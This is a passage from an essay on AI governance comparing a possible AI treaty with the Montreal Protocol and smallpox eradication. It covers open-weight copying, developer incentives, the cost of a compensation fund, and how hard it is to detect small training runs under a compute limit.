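A smuggler of CFCs or centrifuges has to make and ship every item, so each interception reduces the harm. Intercepting one copy of a published model does not, because more copies can be made at almost no cost. Easy copying also removes the time that earlier regimes had to persuade hold-outs. South Korea joined the Montreal Protocol five years late, and Somalia was free of smallpox only in 1977, but both efforts still succeeded. Damage to the ozone layer builds up slowly, so a late member adds only a little to the total. With an open-weight model, the hold-out can do most of the damage on the day of release. An AI regime must therefore reach every capable developer before the first release.

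Developers also profit from release, whereas no country earned money from smallpox. The treaty closed the market for CFCs, but the companies that made them were well placed to sell the replacements. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* adds that most countries expected the benefits of protecting the ozone layer to exceed their costs. A developer can sometimes sell a safer product, as Moonshot did with Kimi K3.1 Pro, but customers who want the strongest model may buy from a competitor.

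Compensating AI developers on the model of the Montreal Protocol would be expensive. The protocol's ozone fund received pledges of about $5 billion over more than three decades, roughly half of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. A similar fund could pay smaller open-weight developers to take precautions such as removing dangerous data, but it could hardly afford to buy out a leading company.

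The last difference is how easily others can detect a breach. Smallpox caused a distinctive rash, and people with the disease could not infect others without showing signs of it. A large data centre is also conspicuous, but a small training run is not. At the speed assumed above, 16 H100 chips would need about five years for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP, so a group could hardly break the MIRI limit with a cluster small enough to avoid registration. If progress in algorithms forced the limit down to 10²² FLOP, the same 16 chips could reach it in 18 days. Inspectors who had begun by watching a few hundred large sites would then have to watch many thousands of small ones, with machines that fit in a single room.
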